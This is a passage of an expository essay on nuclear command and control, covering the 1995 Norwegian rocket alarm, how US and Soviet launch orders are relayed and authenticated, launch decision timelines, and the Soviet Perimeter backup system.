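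### The Norwegian rocket of January 25, 1995

In 1995, by contrast, the Russian radar at Olenegorsk, on the Kola Peninsula, detected a real rocket, and the warning system apparently raised an alarm. Scientists had launched the rocket, a Black Brant XII, from Andøya in northern Norway at about 06:24 UTC on January 25 to study the upper atmosphere. It was much larger than anything previously launched from the site, and it flew toward the North Pole, climbing to about 1,500 kilometers.

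Norway had announced the launch in advance. The most likely explanation is that the notice never reached the radar operators, and it may not have reached the early-warning command center either. Norway later changed its notification procedures.

Nobody outside the Russian government knows for certain how far the alarm escalated. Later that day the news agency Interfax, citing a defense ministry source, reported that Russian missile defenses had shot the rocket down. Russia had no such defenses in the region, and the agency withdrew the story about an hour later. The next day, President Boris Yeltsin said he had used his Cheget during the incident to talk to military leaders.

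Podvig doubts Yeltsin's story. He found no disinterested, knowledgeable source who confirmed that anyone activated the terminals on January 25, and some evidence suggests that officials demonstrated the Cheget to Yeltsin the following day. Tsypkin treats Yeltsin's announcement as an example of how control of the briefcase had become a symbol of political authority, which would have given Yeltsin a reason to publicize it. In 2004, Podvig wrote that the alarm seemed to have gone all the way up the chain of command, but by 2025 he said only that information about the launch appeared to have reached some command center in Moscow.

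The Russian military said the incident showed that the system worked, because officers stopped the alarm in time. Many foreign observers concluded the opposite. Even if the leaders held a call over Kavkaz, standard procedure would have allowed them to issue only the preliminary command, and no account of the incident suggests that they did.

The 1995 alarm was harder to check than the one in 1983 because Russia's satellites could not detect submarine launches. The lack of a satellite warning therefore could not rule out an attack from the Norwegian Sea, and officers had to judge the rocket mainly from its radar track.

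## How a launch order reaches the missiles

Neither the 1983 alarm nor the 1995 one led to a launch order. If a leader gave one, officers would have to turn it into a message and send it to crews in underground control centers, aboard submarines and at bomber bases. The United States and the Soviet Union both mechanized much of this work, but they left different people able to stop it.

### An American order, step by step

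The president first gives the decision to someone who can pass it on. *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century* (Harvey, 2019) lists the possible recipients: the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the head of Strategic Command, the colonel on duty at the Pentagon's command center, or a general or admiral aboard an E-6B command aircraft.

The Pentagon's duty officers normally prepare and send the launch order. According to Blair, they listen to the emergency call and start drafting the order while the president and the advisers are still talking. Once the president has chosen, the officers ask for a code from the "biscuit", the president's identification card, a check that takes a few seconds. They then need about two minutes to format and send the order. Starting the draft early saves time without new equipment, because part of the relay step overlaps with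 the decision.

The resulting Emergency Action Message is shorter than a tweet and contains the strike plan, the time to begin and two kinds of code. The crew checks the Sealed Authentication Code against a code in their safe to confirm that the message came from an authorized command post. The unlock code opens a lock that otherwise keeps the crew from using the weapons. According to Blair, the military installed these locks on the bomber force in 1970, on silo missiles in 1977 and on submarines only in 1997. Throughout the Cold War, therefore, a submarine crew whose members agreed to break the rules could have fired its missiles without a code from shore.

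Officers send the message over several channels at once, including land lines, satellites, radio and relay aircraft. Harvey, a former Pentagon official, says the aim is to have two physically separate links between the president and the forces that can both survive an attack and, where possible, carry replies. Submarines are the hardest to reach. Seawater blocks most radio signals, and the very low frequencies that get through carry little information per second, so it helps greatly to keep the message short.

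Two officers staff each control center for the Minuteman, the American silo missile. They check the authentication code, enter the unlock code and select the targets. In peacetime the missiles are aimed at the open ocean, and Blair compares switching them to their stored wartime targets to changing television channels. The officers then turn their keys at the same time, in switches too far apart for one person to operate. A second control center normally has to do the same before a missile fires. The checklist takes a crew a little more than a minute.

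A submarine crew must also bring the boat to a launch depth of about 150 feet and spin up the gyroscopes that guide the missiles. The missiles then launch one at a time, 15 seconds apart, so a boat firing 20 would need nearly five minutes. Blair adds that if commanders had not raised the alert level beforehand, the submarine would surface to confirm that the order was valid. That would presumably take longer and could give away its position.

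| Stage | Silo missiles | Submarines on patrol |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the president's identity | A few seconds | A few seconds |
| Preparing and sending the message | About 2 minutes | About 2 minutes |
| Crew's checks and launch preparations | A little over 1 minute | Most of the remaining time |
| Total after the president's order | Under 5 minutes | About 15 minutes |

Blair cites *Scientific American* and Bloomberg for the two totals, not official documents. The separate stages for silo missiles add up to three to four minutes, which is consistent with his total. The extra ten minutes matter little for submarines, because they can wait until an attack is over before launching.

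Bombers are much slower. In peacetime they carry no nuclear weapons, and crews need 12 to 24 hours to load them from storage. The bombers would then fly about eight hours to get near their targets, and commanders could call them back by two-way radio during the flight.

### How much time automation saved

SAC first alerted its bombers and missile crews by voice and by teletype, a machine that prints text typed at the other end of a line. In the 1960s it added 465L, a computerized command system descended from SAGE and later known as SACCS.

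By the mid-1970s, the hardware was aging and SAC began to replace it with the SAC Digital Network, or SACDIN. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the new system cost nearly $1 billion, including a later modification. It connected the national leadership, SAC's commander, the bomber bases and the missile crews. Its designers emphasized delivering an Emergency Action Message across the network within 15 seconds.

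A rough calculation with assumed numbers shows how much time a teletype saves over reading a message aloud. Suppose the message has 100 characters. A controller reading two characters a second, so that crews can write them down, needs 50 seconds to read it once or 100 seconds to read it twice. A teletype running at 60 words a minute prints about six characters a second and finishes in about 17 seconds.

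A teletype on an open line was already almost as fast as SACDIN's 15-second standard. Delays would have come when a line was busy or when an operator had to take a message from one circuit and resend it on another. A computer network can do that forwarding automatically. SACDIN probably saved a minute or two compared with voice, but how much it saved compared with teletype depended on how many people had to handle the message. It also let crews reply over the same network, so headquarters could find out which of them had received an order.

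Changing a missile's targets took far longer than sending it an order. With early Minuteman missiles, a maintenance team had to travel to the silo to load new target data. In the 1970s the Air Force installed a system called the Command Data Buffer, which let launch crews send the data from their control centers. This would not have helped a president who had to respond within minutes, because that president would almost certainly choose a prepared plan with targets already stored in the missiles. A new plan can still take hours or days, by Blair's estimate, largely because people have to work it out first.

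In the 1990s, the Air Force gave Minuteman crews new consoles that combined message handling with launch control. Crews had previously received orders on one set of equipment and operated the missiles from another. With the new consoles, they had less to copy from one to the other, so they were less likely to make a mistake under pressure. The officers still had to validate the order and turn their keys.

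By this point, transmission took at most 15 seconds of the five minutes that Blair allows for a silo launch, so a faster network could save little time. People use most of the remaining time to confirm who gave the order, write it correctly, compare the codes and work through the launch checklist. Saving much more time would require removing some of those checks.

### What a launch crew can check

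The codes protect well against random errors. Noise on a telephone line could by chance produce a BOMARC firing command within minutes, but a longer code makes such an accident far less likely.

Random noise is a minor threat to a modern launch order because it is unlikely to produce a valid authentication code. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a code has six characters, each a letter or a digit, and a faulty circuit produces one complete random message every second. There are 36⁶, or about 2.2 billion, possible codes, so the circuit would take 69 years on average to produce the right one. With eight characters, it would take about 89,000 years.

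Blair notes that crews assume a valid order came from the president, although the Pentagon and the alternate command centers hold every code that a launch order contains. A crew therefore cannot distinguish a president's order from one that officers at a command center sent without permission. The two-person rule at the command center is the safeguard against such an order.

Crews also cannot judge whether the decision was a good one. The message identifies a plan but contains no evidence of an attack, so it would look the same if the president had acted on a false alarm. Individual officers might still refuse to fire, but they train to check whether an order is authentic, and they would have about a minute to think about anything else.

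Strategic Command's officers, who normally receive the message when the crews do, would have little more chance to intervene. Blair thinks they could send an order to stop, but that it would almost certainly arrive too late. If Strategic Command had taken over from the Pentagon's command center, however, its officers could withhold the message.

### The Soviet command network

According to Ryabikhin, the first Soviet missile units used a simple command system borrowed from the artillery. Orders came over general military communications, and the units held the codes they needed to carry them out. The system relied heavily on the discipline of local officers.

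Automated command systems, including one called Signal, later took over the delivery of orders. Podvig's 2001 book, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, describes a system in which the codes that release the weapons travel with the launch order. The order also contains a unique code to prove that it is authentic and another that identifies the chosen mode of operation. Like the American locks, this design moved physical control of the weapons away from their operators and toward central command.

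A Soviet order would start at the General Staff's central command post and pass down the chain of command to the missile launchers. Relay stations would carry it to submarines and bombers. The network had many backup channels, and in a crisis the military could add mobile relay stations and command posts aboard aircraft and trains. The rocket forces have their own command post, in a bunker 30 meters underground at Vlasikha, near Moscow. Ryabikhin says it is in constant contact with combat posts where almost 6,000 officers are on duty.

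The Federation of American Scientists describes two ways for the General Staff to launch. It can send the codes to the commanders of individual weapons, whose crews carry out the launch, much as in the United States. Crews on submarines in port have shown they can fire from the pier within 9 to 15 minutes of receiving an order. The General Staff can also launch land-based missiles remotely, from command centers near Moscow or other sites such as Penza, bypassing both the intermediate commanders and the launch crews.

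A silo crew already works at a distance from its missiles and fires them by sending an electrical signal. If a higher command post can send an equivalent signal with the right codes, it can launch the missiles remotely, without any action by the crew. But a submarine crew has to bring the boat to the right depth, and a bomber crew has to take off and fly to the target, so remote launch could not remove people from every part of the Soviet force.

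The evidence for remote launch is good but not conclusive. The 2001 book also says that silo missiles could fire without the regimental crew, but it says this when describing Perimeter, the backup system whose command rockets broadcast launch orders. The two accounts are not fully independent, because both cite work by Blair and by Yarynich, the retired Soviet communications officer.

In 2019 Ryabikhin presented the ability to send orders directly to launchers as a feature of a new, fifth-generation command system, whose first parts were due after 2016. This raises a further doubt, because the ability was not entirely new if the Soviet Union could already launch silo missiles remotely. The new system may extend direct orders to mobile launchers, which drive out of their bases to avoid attack, but Ryabikhin does not say so.

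### Different people in the loop

American commanders can also bypass the underground crews by launching missiles from an aircraft. In April 2017, a control system aboard an E-6 over the Pacific launched an unarmed Minuteman in a test, while an Air Force officer on the plane monitored it. Officers on the aircraft take over the job of the crew below ground, so this method still requires a launch crew.

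The two countries' emergency rockets differ in a similar way. In the early 1960s the United States developed the Emergency Rocket Communications System to broadcast launch codes from a missile in flight if leaders had no other way to send them. Cortino and Murphy write that it sent the codes to operating centers, where crews could act on them. The Soviet command rockets could send their signal straight to the missile launchers.

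Both governments could therefore say they kept a human in the loop while meaning different people. In the American system, the phrase includes junior officers who receive the order and turn the keys. When the Soviet system used remote launch, the last people who could stop an order were at a central command post.

The difference matters most if something goes wrong after an order leaves the center. If a fault or an intruder put a false order into the network, an American crew could notice a wrong code or a strange format, while on the Soviet remote route only the equipment could reject the order. The crew would add much less protection in either country if a false alarm had deceived a leader, because the order itself would be genuine.

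In the mid-1970s, officers at nearly every Soviet rocket command center recognized a false order to go on combat alert that the automatic equipment had failed to catch. A false launch order would have faced stronger barriers, including the preliminary command.

The Soviet design had advantages too. It could work after an attack had killed the local crews, and the General Staff did not have to depend on hundreds of junior officers obeying an order to start or join a nuclear war. Both made it more likely that an ordered launch would happen, which is the "always" half of the always/never standard. The American arrangement was less certain in this respect because its crews could die or refuse to turn their keys. The second control center and the aircraft reduced that risk without removing people altogether.

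### How links fail

A command network can fail to deliver a leader's genuine order. Russia came close to this failure in the 1990s, when its equipment was years overdue for replacement. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the central command system periodically went into a "loss of regime" mode, in which it could not send commands.

In a few incidents, the same network also produced false reports to the center that individual silos or regiments were in "combat mode". The main system could still block an accidental launch, but officers at the center had wrong information about the state of their own weapons.

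In January 1997, Defense Minister Igor Rodionov warned President Yeltsin that Russia might soon lose the ability to control its missiles. He had a reason to stress the danger, because the armed forces were short of money. Other Russian officials repeatedly denied that control was weakening. The reported faults support Rodionov's complaint about unreliable equipment, but they are not evidence that missiles were about to launch by themselves. A command center's failure to send orders is more likely to prevent retaliation than to cause a war, unless leaders fear losing control and decide to act early.

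American links are also vulnerable. Blair says secure communications are far less reliable when the president is traveling or leaving for a safer place, which is when an attack might force a decision. Harvey worries that the links could be damaged earlier in a war, before a nuclear attack. America's AEHF communications satellites carry both ordinary military messages and nuclear ones, so an enemy who attacked one to disrupt a conventional battle would also damage the nuclear network. The president might then have to respond to a nuclear attack using links that had been failing for days.

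Extra links help only if no single event can cut them all. A nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere can disturb radio signals, and it produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics over a very wide area, so two separate radio systems may both fail. Harvey therefore considers shielding the equipment as important as having physically different routes.

Intruders could also attack the start of the chain. Blair describes a growing danger that a cyberattack might produce a false presidential command with convincing authentication. Launch crews would struggle to detect the forgery because the Pentagon would have sent them a properly coded message. Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman have proposed that, before any first use of nuclear weapons, the defense secretary confirm that the order came from the president and the attorney general certify that it is legal. This would put two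 more people between a forged command and the Emergency Action Message, but it would also take time. The delay is easier to accept for first use than for a response to missiles already in flight.

### What new equipment would change

Harvey wrote in 2019 that the American system still had essentially its 1970s design, with electronics ranging from 1960s vintage to modern. His first priority was to repair the existing network, including its "thin line", the minimum set of links meant to survive a nuclear attack. His second was to design a new system for other kinds of nuclear conflict and put it into service over 10 to 15 years.

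The second priority is helping the president consult others before deciding, rather than sending launch orders faster. Harvey compares the Cold War decision to a multiple-choice test, in which a president picks one of a few large attack plans. Deciding about a limited nuclear attack during a regional war would be more like an essay test, because the president might want to consult allies, ask about missile defenses and conventional options, or talk to the enemy. These conversations need much more capacity than a short coded order, and they need secure voice, video and data links that keep working after nuclear explosions.

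Cortino and Murphy report that the Pentagon is moving nuclear communications toward internet-like networks and digital services, which may not have been proven in every kind of damaged environment. Such networks can automatically route a message around a broken link. But they also depend on more software, and a flaw shared by many parts of the network could make several routes fail at once.

Russia's modernization appears aimed more directly at the weapons. Besides sending orders straight to launchers, the new system can reportedly provide "inflight targeting" for newer missiles, including the land-based Yars and the submarine-launched Bulava, but older Russian missiles cannot use it. Ryabikhin does not explain the term. It could mean changing a missile's target after launch, which would be a major departure from missiles that follow stored instructions, or be a loose translation of remote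 retargeting before launch.

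## How many minutes the human decision takes, and whether it is the bottleneck

A president who wants to fire before enemy warheads land has only the minutes that the other steps leave over. As a formula, the decision window W is

W = F − D − A − R − L − C

Here F is the flight time of the first warhead that could stop the launch, and D is the time until sensors detect the attack. A is the time it takes to assess the attack, confer and brief the president. R is the time to relay the order, L is the time crews take to complete the launch procedure, and C is the time a missile takes to get clear of explosions around its silo.

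In 1968, SAC planners considered a "pindown" attack, in which Soviet submarines would explode warheads in the air above the Minuteman fields to keep the missiles from getting out. Their discussion is among the declassified records on launch on warning that the National Security Archive (2019) published. Soviet ICBMs would take about 30 minutes to arrive, but submarine missiles fired at the same time could start blocking the launch after 15.

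### Two attacks, step by step

A satellite detects a launch after about a minute. According to Blair, warning crews then have three minutes to give a preliminary judgment on whether North America is under attack, and the head of Strategic Command may have to brief the president in as little as 30 seconds. Relaying the order takes about two minutes, and silo missiles can leave the ground within five minutes of the president's decision. A 1975 report by the research organization RAND, also in the National Security Archive collection, says they reach high altitude after about seven minutes, which suggests the climb takes about two minutes.

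| Minutes | ICBM attack, satellite warning only | ICBM attack, radar must confirm | Close submarine attack, satellite warning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 | 30 | 15 |
| Detection | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Preliminary assessment | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Conference and briefing | 0.5 | 5 (assumed) | 0.5 |
| Relaying the order | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Launch procedure | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Getting clear | 2 | 2 | 2 |
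| Decision window | 18.5 | 5 | 3.5 |

The window of 18.5 minutes is a best case, which assumes that the president is on the line the moment the assessment ends and that nobody waits for a second sensor. Commander James Martin gave a similar figure at the time, telling a panel of government advisers on arms control around 1970 that a president would have about 20 minutes to decide whether to launch on warning.

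The middle column is closer to what American rules require, because a forward radar does not detect an ICBM until about 10 minutes after launch. Officials could recover some of that time by calling the president while they wait for the radar.

A close submarine attack leaves so little time that a radar would have to confirm it almost immediately. The flight time could also be shorter than fifteen minutes if the target were the command system instead of the silos. A 1981 Pentagon analysis considered an attack that would hit American command and communications three and a half minutes after the first missile left the water. It concluded that no combination of equipment and procedures could assess the warning, get a decision and send the order in that time. This is consistent with the table, in which detection and preliminary assessment alone take four minutes.

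### Why the published estimates differ

Jeffrey Lewis writes in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* that the president would have two or three minutes at best to decide. Andrew Brown cites a figure four times as long, from a 2012 commission of the disarmament group Global Zero.

| Source | Minutes for the president | What the president does in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis | 2 to 3 at best | Weighs options and considers alternatives |
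| Blair | 6 or less in some high-threat situations | Deliberates and decides after a briefing |
| Congressional Research Service | Under 10 | Absorbs the information, reviews options and decides |
| Global Zero commission, quoted by Brown | 12 at most | Decides whether and how to respond |

The estimates differ partly because the sources define the decision differently. The Congressional Research Service includes the time a president needs to absorb the information, while Lewis counts only the time spent weighing options. A five-minute briefing would account for most of the gap.

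The sources also allow different amounts of time for establishing that the attack is real. Lewis starts from a flight of about 30 minutes and subtracts 27 or 28, which leaves two or three for the decision. Relaying the order, launching the missiles and getting them clear takes about seven of the subtracted minutes, so roughly 20 remain for everything before the decision. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2016) describes a timeline by Lewis and his colleague Dave Schmerler that deducts time to detect the attack, verify it and alert the president. Twenty minutes is slow compared with the alarms of 1979 and 1980, when officers reached a judgment within minutes, but a real attack might well take longer to confirm than a computer fault took to dismiss. In the title of a 2016 article listed by the Congressional Research Service, Lewis instead gives presidents four minutes.

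Blair seems to have based his figure on exercises rather than calculating it by subtraction. He describes officers in these exercises pressing the president to decide in six minutes or less, and he gave "roughly six minutes" again in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A*. The procedure gives a president this much time, which may be less than the missiles' flight time would allow.

Brown also gives a range of 18 to 28 minutes, but this covers assessment and conferring as well as the decision. He subtracts only the time the launch procedure takes, which is two minutes for ICBMs and twelve for submarines. The 18-minute figure matters little because it applies to submarines, which can wait to launch.

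For an attack by ICBMs alone, an estimate of five to ten minutes for the human decision best fits the known steps. Lewis's two or three minutes is a better estimate for an attack from a nearby submarine, although he derived it from a longer missile flight.

### What "bottleneck" can mean

People who call the human decision a bottleneck may mean that it is the longest step, that it determines whether missiles can be launched before the incoming warheads arrive, or that it is the easiest step to shorten.

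A step's length is the easiest thing to measure but the least useful to a planner. The steps mostly run one after another, so a minute saved in the longest step is worth no more than a minute saved in the shortest.

To find out whether the leader's decision determines success, compare the window W with H, the time the leader takes. If H is no longer than W, the missiles get away. If W is zero or less, they are too late even if the leader decides instantly. The leader's speed makes the difference only when

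0 < W < H

If the leader takes six minutes to decide, the missiles in the table's first column would launch with more than 12 minutes to spare. The launch would be a minute late if radar had to confirm the attack, and two and a half minutes late in the submarine attack. A faster leader could have saved the missiles in both of those late cases, but no leader could have been fast enough in the attack that the Pentagon analyzed in 1981.

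Shortening the leader's decision is nearly always the least expensive way to save time, because a shorter briefing needs no new equipment. But if a president gives up three minutes of deliberation, there is less time in which someone might notice a mistake. Other parts of launching under attack are expensive. The Office of Technology Assessment's *MX Missile Basing*, which compared ways to protect a new American ICBM, found that launch under attack was the only option in which command and communications drove the total cost.

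| Forces or threat | Longest step | Would a faster leader have saved the launch? | Cheapest useful saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombers in the 1950s | Getting aircraft and weapons ready | Rarely, since bombers could take off first | Keeping some bombers on alert |
| Slow-fueling missiles around 1960 | Preparing the missiles | Probably not for most of the slowest ones | None, so the Air Force replaced them |
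| Quick-launch silo missiles | Deliberation, or the wait for radar | Yes, if the leader took longer than the window | A shorter briefing and decision |
| Close submarine attack | Deliberation, unless it is cut short | Yes with a few minutes left, no with none | A shorter briefing and decision |

### Bombers and slow-fueling missiles

In the 1950s, leaders facing a bomber attack would have had hours. According to a National Security Council study from about 1960, the radar line across the far north would leave enough time to make decisions and get American bombers into the air. The crews could also take off before anyone decided on war, because headquarters could recall them. Preparing the bombers took longer than deciding, and SAC shortened the preparation by keeping part of its bomber force on alert. From 1958, Brown writes, some armed bombers were in the air at all times.

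Soviet forces took much longer to prepare, so a long wait would have followed a quick decision in Moscow. According to Podvig, the first Soviet nuclear weapons were stored as components, and specialized crews had to assemble them. Later, a directorate of the defense ministry kept complete weapons in its own depots and would have had to deliver them to the bombers. Even the early Soviet ballistic missiles stood on duty without warheads.

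The early American Atlas missiles used liquid oxygen, which crews loaded shortly before launch. In 1961, Senator John Stennis asked Defense Secretary Robert McNamara whether the 15 minutes of warning expected from the BMEWS radars would be enough to launch before the first impact. McNamara replied that it would be enough to assess the warning, hold an emergency conference with the president, send the order and launch all the alert bombers, all the Atlas E missiles and a third of the older Atlas D missiles. All these forces would have waited for the same decision, so it must have been the missiles and their launch sites that kept most of the Atlas Ds from launching in time.

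McNamara's answer was probably optimistic. The National Security Archive says 15 minutes is hardly enough time for leaders to assess the situation, decide and transmit an order. McNamara was also replying to a senator who wanted reassurance about American defenses. If he overestimated how quickly a president could act, the decision might have delayed the bombers and the faster missiles as well.

The Security Council study raised a different objection to firing missiles on warning. Nobody could recall them, so the study doubted that American doctrine would allow a launch based only on a warning system. Speeding up the launch made that problem worse because it left less time to discover that the warning was false.

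### Quick-launch missiles

The Minuteman burned solid fuel, which removed the delay for fueling. In the fall of 1962, the secretary of the Air Force told President Kennedy that the first twenty missiles, once on normal alert, could all be launched in 30 seconds.

The complete procedure took much longer. A study by the aerospace company McDonnell Douglas, written when satellites could give nearly 30 minutes' warning, allowed four minutes for decoding messages and transmitting the launch command, and 11 more for the crews to receive the order, check it and carry it out. The crews had once needed only six minutes. According to the study, the Air Force set the longer interval so that no crew would fire before all of them were ready. Blair, who served as a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, disputed the 11-minute figure. According to the National Security Archive, he thought that a launch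 took three minutes at most by then, and that 11 minutes may have been the standard in the late 1960s.

If the study described an earlier rule correctly, the Air Force could have saved several minutes by changing its instructions, without building anything or hurrying the president.

*Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse* (Ford 2010) reports that by the late Cold War, about 90 percent of the Minuteman force could launch within three minutes of receiving a valid order, and cites estimates of up to 80 percent for Soviet ICBMs. In a response based on satellite warning alone, six minutes of deliberation would therefore take longer than any other single step. If officials waited for radar, that wait would be longer than the deliberation.

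### The case that leaders were not what limited speed

Better machines gave leaders time they had not had before. BMEWS alone gave 15 minutes of warning, and McDonnell Douglas allowed 15 minutes for relaying and carrying out an order, which would have left a president no time to decide. A satellite that detected the launch after one minute would have left 14 minutes for assessment and decision under the same procedures. Cutting the relay and launch steps to five minutes would have raised this to 24, before subtracting the time the missiles needed to get clear.

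These extra minutes were useful only if leaders could trust the data. In 1969, Lawrence Lynn, an analyst on the National Security Council staff, wrote that half of the initial reports from American over-the-horizon radar were false. He expected the new satellites to produce perhaps one false alarm a year. In 1970, a panel reviewing the Defense Department warned that a president might not be sure an attack was under way until nuclear explosions confirmed it. In that case, even a president who could decide in seconds would have had to wait for better evidence.

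Because the Soviet plan was to wait for explosions before ordering a launch, only the preliminary command had to be given during the missiles' flight time. In a study requested by Congress, Chambers and colleagues argue that an American president also "can take as much time as he or she needs", and they note the policy of not relying on prompt launch. President Reagan had written in a secret directive that the United States would not rely on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner", but that Soviet planners should remain unsure how it would respond.

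The study's other scenarios involve longer decisions. According to the study, the most likely reason for considering prompt nuclear use is a regional war in which an adversary has already used a nuclear weapon. A president might then feel pressure to respond within hours or days, before the adversary fired again or allies lost confidence, but would not have to decide before an incoming missile landed. Human deliberation could easily be the longest step in the response without preventing it.

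In 1979, Odom objected that the launch-under-attack option in the American war plan targeted Soviet silos that would already be empty, along with some conventional military targets. A larger attack ordered minutes later might fail in part because explosions from the first would destroy the warheads that followed. If Odom was right about the targets, the United States would have gained little by launching its Minuteman missiles before they were destroyed.

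### The case that they were

Military planners sometimes treated the leaders' own procedures as a delay. In a 1968 discussion of pindown, SAC's planners called firing on warning the best military answer but politically unacceptable. They thought this might change with new sensors and "streamlined national command authority procedures". They also wanted shorter launch times and changes to safety rules and crew checklists, so they saw the leaders as one source of delay among several.

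Diplomats had faced the same problem a decade earlier. In 1958, British Prime Minister Harold Macmillan asked President Eisenhower to agree on a procedure for deciding jointly on nuclear retaliation. Robert Fearey, a State Department official, concluded that the two leaders could not consult once bombs were falling, but might have time if sensors detected an attack that was still approaching. The resulting agreement left the decision to the circumstances at the time, so Washington could skip the consultation if it took too long.

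A 1978 Pentagon study considered launch under attack as a way to protect the ICBM force and rejected it as a substitute for better missiles. The president and every possible successor would have to know the warning systems thoroughly and be ready to decide in very little time. If communications with the president failed, authority would have to pass quickly to someone who had survived and knew the situation. According to the study, a president could decide within a few minutes, but policy should not require it.

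Assembling the president's advisers can also take too long. Blair writes that during exercises and real missile launches in the decade before 2018, key advisers often did not get notice of the emergency call in time. Sometimes none joined, which left the president alone with the head of Strategic Command. A faster computer would not help if the advisers were asleep or away from a secure telephone.

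The pressure is greatest if an attack threatens the president. Chambers and colleagues consider a strike on the leadership the most worrying threat to decision time, especially one using cruise missiles or maneuvering hypersonic gliders. Existing radars and satellites are poorly placed to detect and track these weapons, so a president who already feared losing contact with the forces might be warned very late.

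Blair writes that, to avoid running out of time, Strategic Command may start the notification process before anyone has confirmed an attack, or even before a foreign missile has launched. Starting early gives a president more minutes but less reliable information. As a result of this practice, presidents have received warnings of ambiguous threats several times, whereas even the most serious alarms of the Cold War did not reach them.

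### Which case is stronger

For the bombers and slow missiles of the 1950s and early 1960s, readiness and the quality of warning mattered more than the human decision, which was not the bottleneck. The argument that leaders became the bottleneck is much stronger for silo missiles that can launch within minutes, but only if the president insists on firing before the first impact. Even then, the decision determines the outcome only when an attack leaves the president some time to decide, but not enough.

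Chambers and colleagues are right that nothing compels a president to decide within the window. But to wait, a president would have to be willing to lose the silo missiles and trust the submarines and command links to survive. The policy of not relying on prompt launch makes waiting possible, but officers on an emergency call might not present it as a normal option. Blair writes that "jamming" the president, or pressing for quick retaliation, is still the norm.

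The value of a faster decision also depends on whether the attack is real. The Carnegie Endowment sorts the possible outcomes by whether an attack is under way and whether the president orders an immediate response. Speed can help only if the attack is real and a prompt response would do some good. If the alarm is false, a president who takes longer to decide is more likely to learn of the error before ordering a launch.

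In November 1979, officers took almost six minutes to reject a false alarm. In the best case for an ICBM attack, a president's briefing would end four and a half minutes after launch, so a president who decided immediately could have ordered retaliation before the officers finished checking. Nobody called the president in 1979, so this comparison exaggerates how close the country came to retaliating. But cutting deliberation could still remove the minutes in which officers have caught errors.

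Chambers and colleagues think a launch is extremely unlikely when there is no threat. They are more worried that a president in the middle of a war might misread an adversary's intentions or the effects of an American strike. They also describe the opposite mistake, in which a president waits for certainty and the adversary fires again. They acknowledge that later research should involve more former political leaders. Their participation matters because political leaders make the decision, and a president who has rarely practiced the process may find it harder to follow than military staff do.

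### Ways to give a president more time

Chambers and colleagues expect preparing the people involved to bring the greatest benefit for the least money. Senior advisers rarely practice these decisions, so the study recommends regular exercises and a handbook for crises with each nuclear-armed adversary. A former elected official could stand in for a president too busy to take part in the exercises. Officials had already rewritten the scripts for emergency calls to sound more like a conversation and less like an interrogation. These changes might let the president spend fewer of the available minutes learning what the choices mean.

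According to the study, better warning sensors would help much less, because even perfect detection would save only seconds or minutes in a large missile attack. The time budget supports this for the first detection, which already takes satellites only about a minute. Faster confirmation could help more, since the second column of the table includes a wait of about nine minutes between the satellite's detection and the radar's. That confirmation would have to come from a sensor that did not share the satellite's weaknesses.

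Intelligence gathered before a launch might save more time than either. During the Cold War, American analysts followed the routine movements of Soviet nuclear forces closely enough to notice changes, but the government later paid less attention to this work. Chambers and colleagues want to revive it so that officials can start discussing responses before any missile is launched. Analysts could misread a harmless exercise, but Chambers and colleagues consider this risk manageable because a warning would start discussions, not a launch.

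Other proposals would reduce the need for a quick decision. The study gives high priority to command links that can survive an attack. It also suggests designing the next ICBM so that a mobile version remains possible. The Obama administration considered mobile missiles for the same purpose but rejected them, and cost and public opposition would still be obstacles. Fast conventional weapons might replace nuclear ones against a few targets.

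Chambers and colleagues reject "de-alerting", which means making missiles physically unable to launch for hours or days. Brown lists methods such as pinning open safety switches, covering silos with earth or storing warheads separately. Chambers and colleagues object that in a crisis both sides might race to make their missiles ready again, and that one might attack before the other had finished. They add that crews would get less practice. These are serious objections to one country de-alerting alone. Chambers and colleagues are more open to an agreement with Russia, though they doubt that Russia would accept one.

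Brown proposes changing the president's instructions to the military instead of changing the missiles. A president would order the military to plan and practice for retaliation days after an attack, with some forces still on alert. Because the missiles would stay ready, this answers the study's objection about a race, but not its other objection, that an adversary who learned of the change might be less afraid to attack the silos.

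Ford, a former State Department official, reaches a similar conclusion, though he is more sympathetic to deterrence. He argues that the ability to launch on warning matters less than a leader's reasons for using it. He would keep the option but strengthen missile defenses and, above all, the command system, so that waiting became a credible choice. His proposal would cost far more than new instructions, but it would also address a president's fear of being unable to give an order later.

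In 2013, the Obama administration told the Pentagon to look for ways to reduce the role of launch under attack in its planning, but to keep the ability to do it.

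## Attempts to automate the firing decision, and where they stopped

If a computer could order a launch, a country would not need to allow time for its leader to decide, and it could retaliate even if its whole leadership were dead. Soviet officials discussed such a system, and two American specialists suggested one in 2019, but no country is known to have put one into service. Nuclear-armed missile defenses went further toward automatic firing because some of their interceptors had only seconds to reach an incoming warhead.

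### Perimeter

Soviet control over nuclear weapons was so centralized that an attack on Moscow might have left the surviving missiles without orders. Perimeter, the backup system, could send those orders by command rocket. According to Podvig's 2001 book, *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces*, the rockets would fly over the missile fields and broadcast the launch order and unlocking codes for 20 to 50 minutes. Submarines and bombers could probably receive the signal too.

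A test on November 13, 1984, appears to have used the whole chain. *The Dead Hand* (Smith, 2009) describes a missile taking off from Kapustin Yar in southern Russia and, about 40 minutes later, an R-36M ICBM leaving its silo in Kazakhstan. Western spy satellites observed the test, but it attracted little attention.

A command center could order a launch without the supreme commander only if he had given permission in advance, contact with him had been lost, and seismic and other detectors had registered nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. The arrangement stayed switched off in peacetime because it required his advance permission.

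The original plan for Perimeter would have gone further. A leader who received the first signs of an attack could activate the system's command post and wait. If the warning proved false, the leader would send an order to stop. If no order arrived within a set time, the command rockets would launch automatically. The leader would not have had to choose between firing on doubtful data and risking death before giving an order.

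Under this plan, the system would have launched unless it received a stop order, whereas ordinary Soviet procedure required an order to launch. According to the 2001 book, the automatic mode was potentially dangerous because the process might have been unstoppable once it had begun, and the officials who decided on deployment considered this risk. The book does not specify what might have gone wrong. One obvious possibility is a broken communication link between the leader and the command post. A living leader's stop order would then not have arrived, and the launch would have gone ahead as if the leader were dead.

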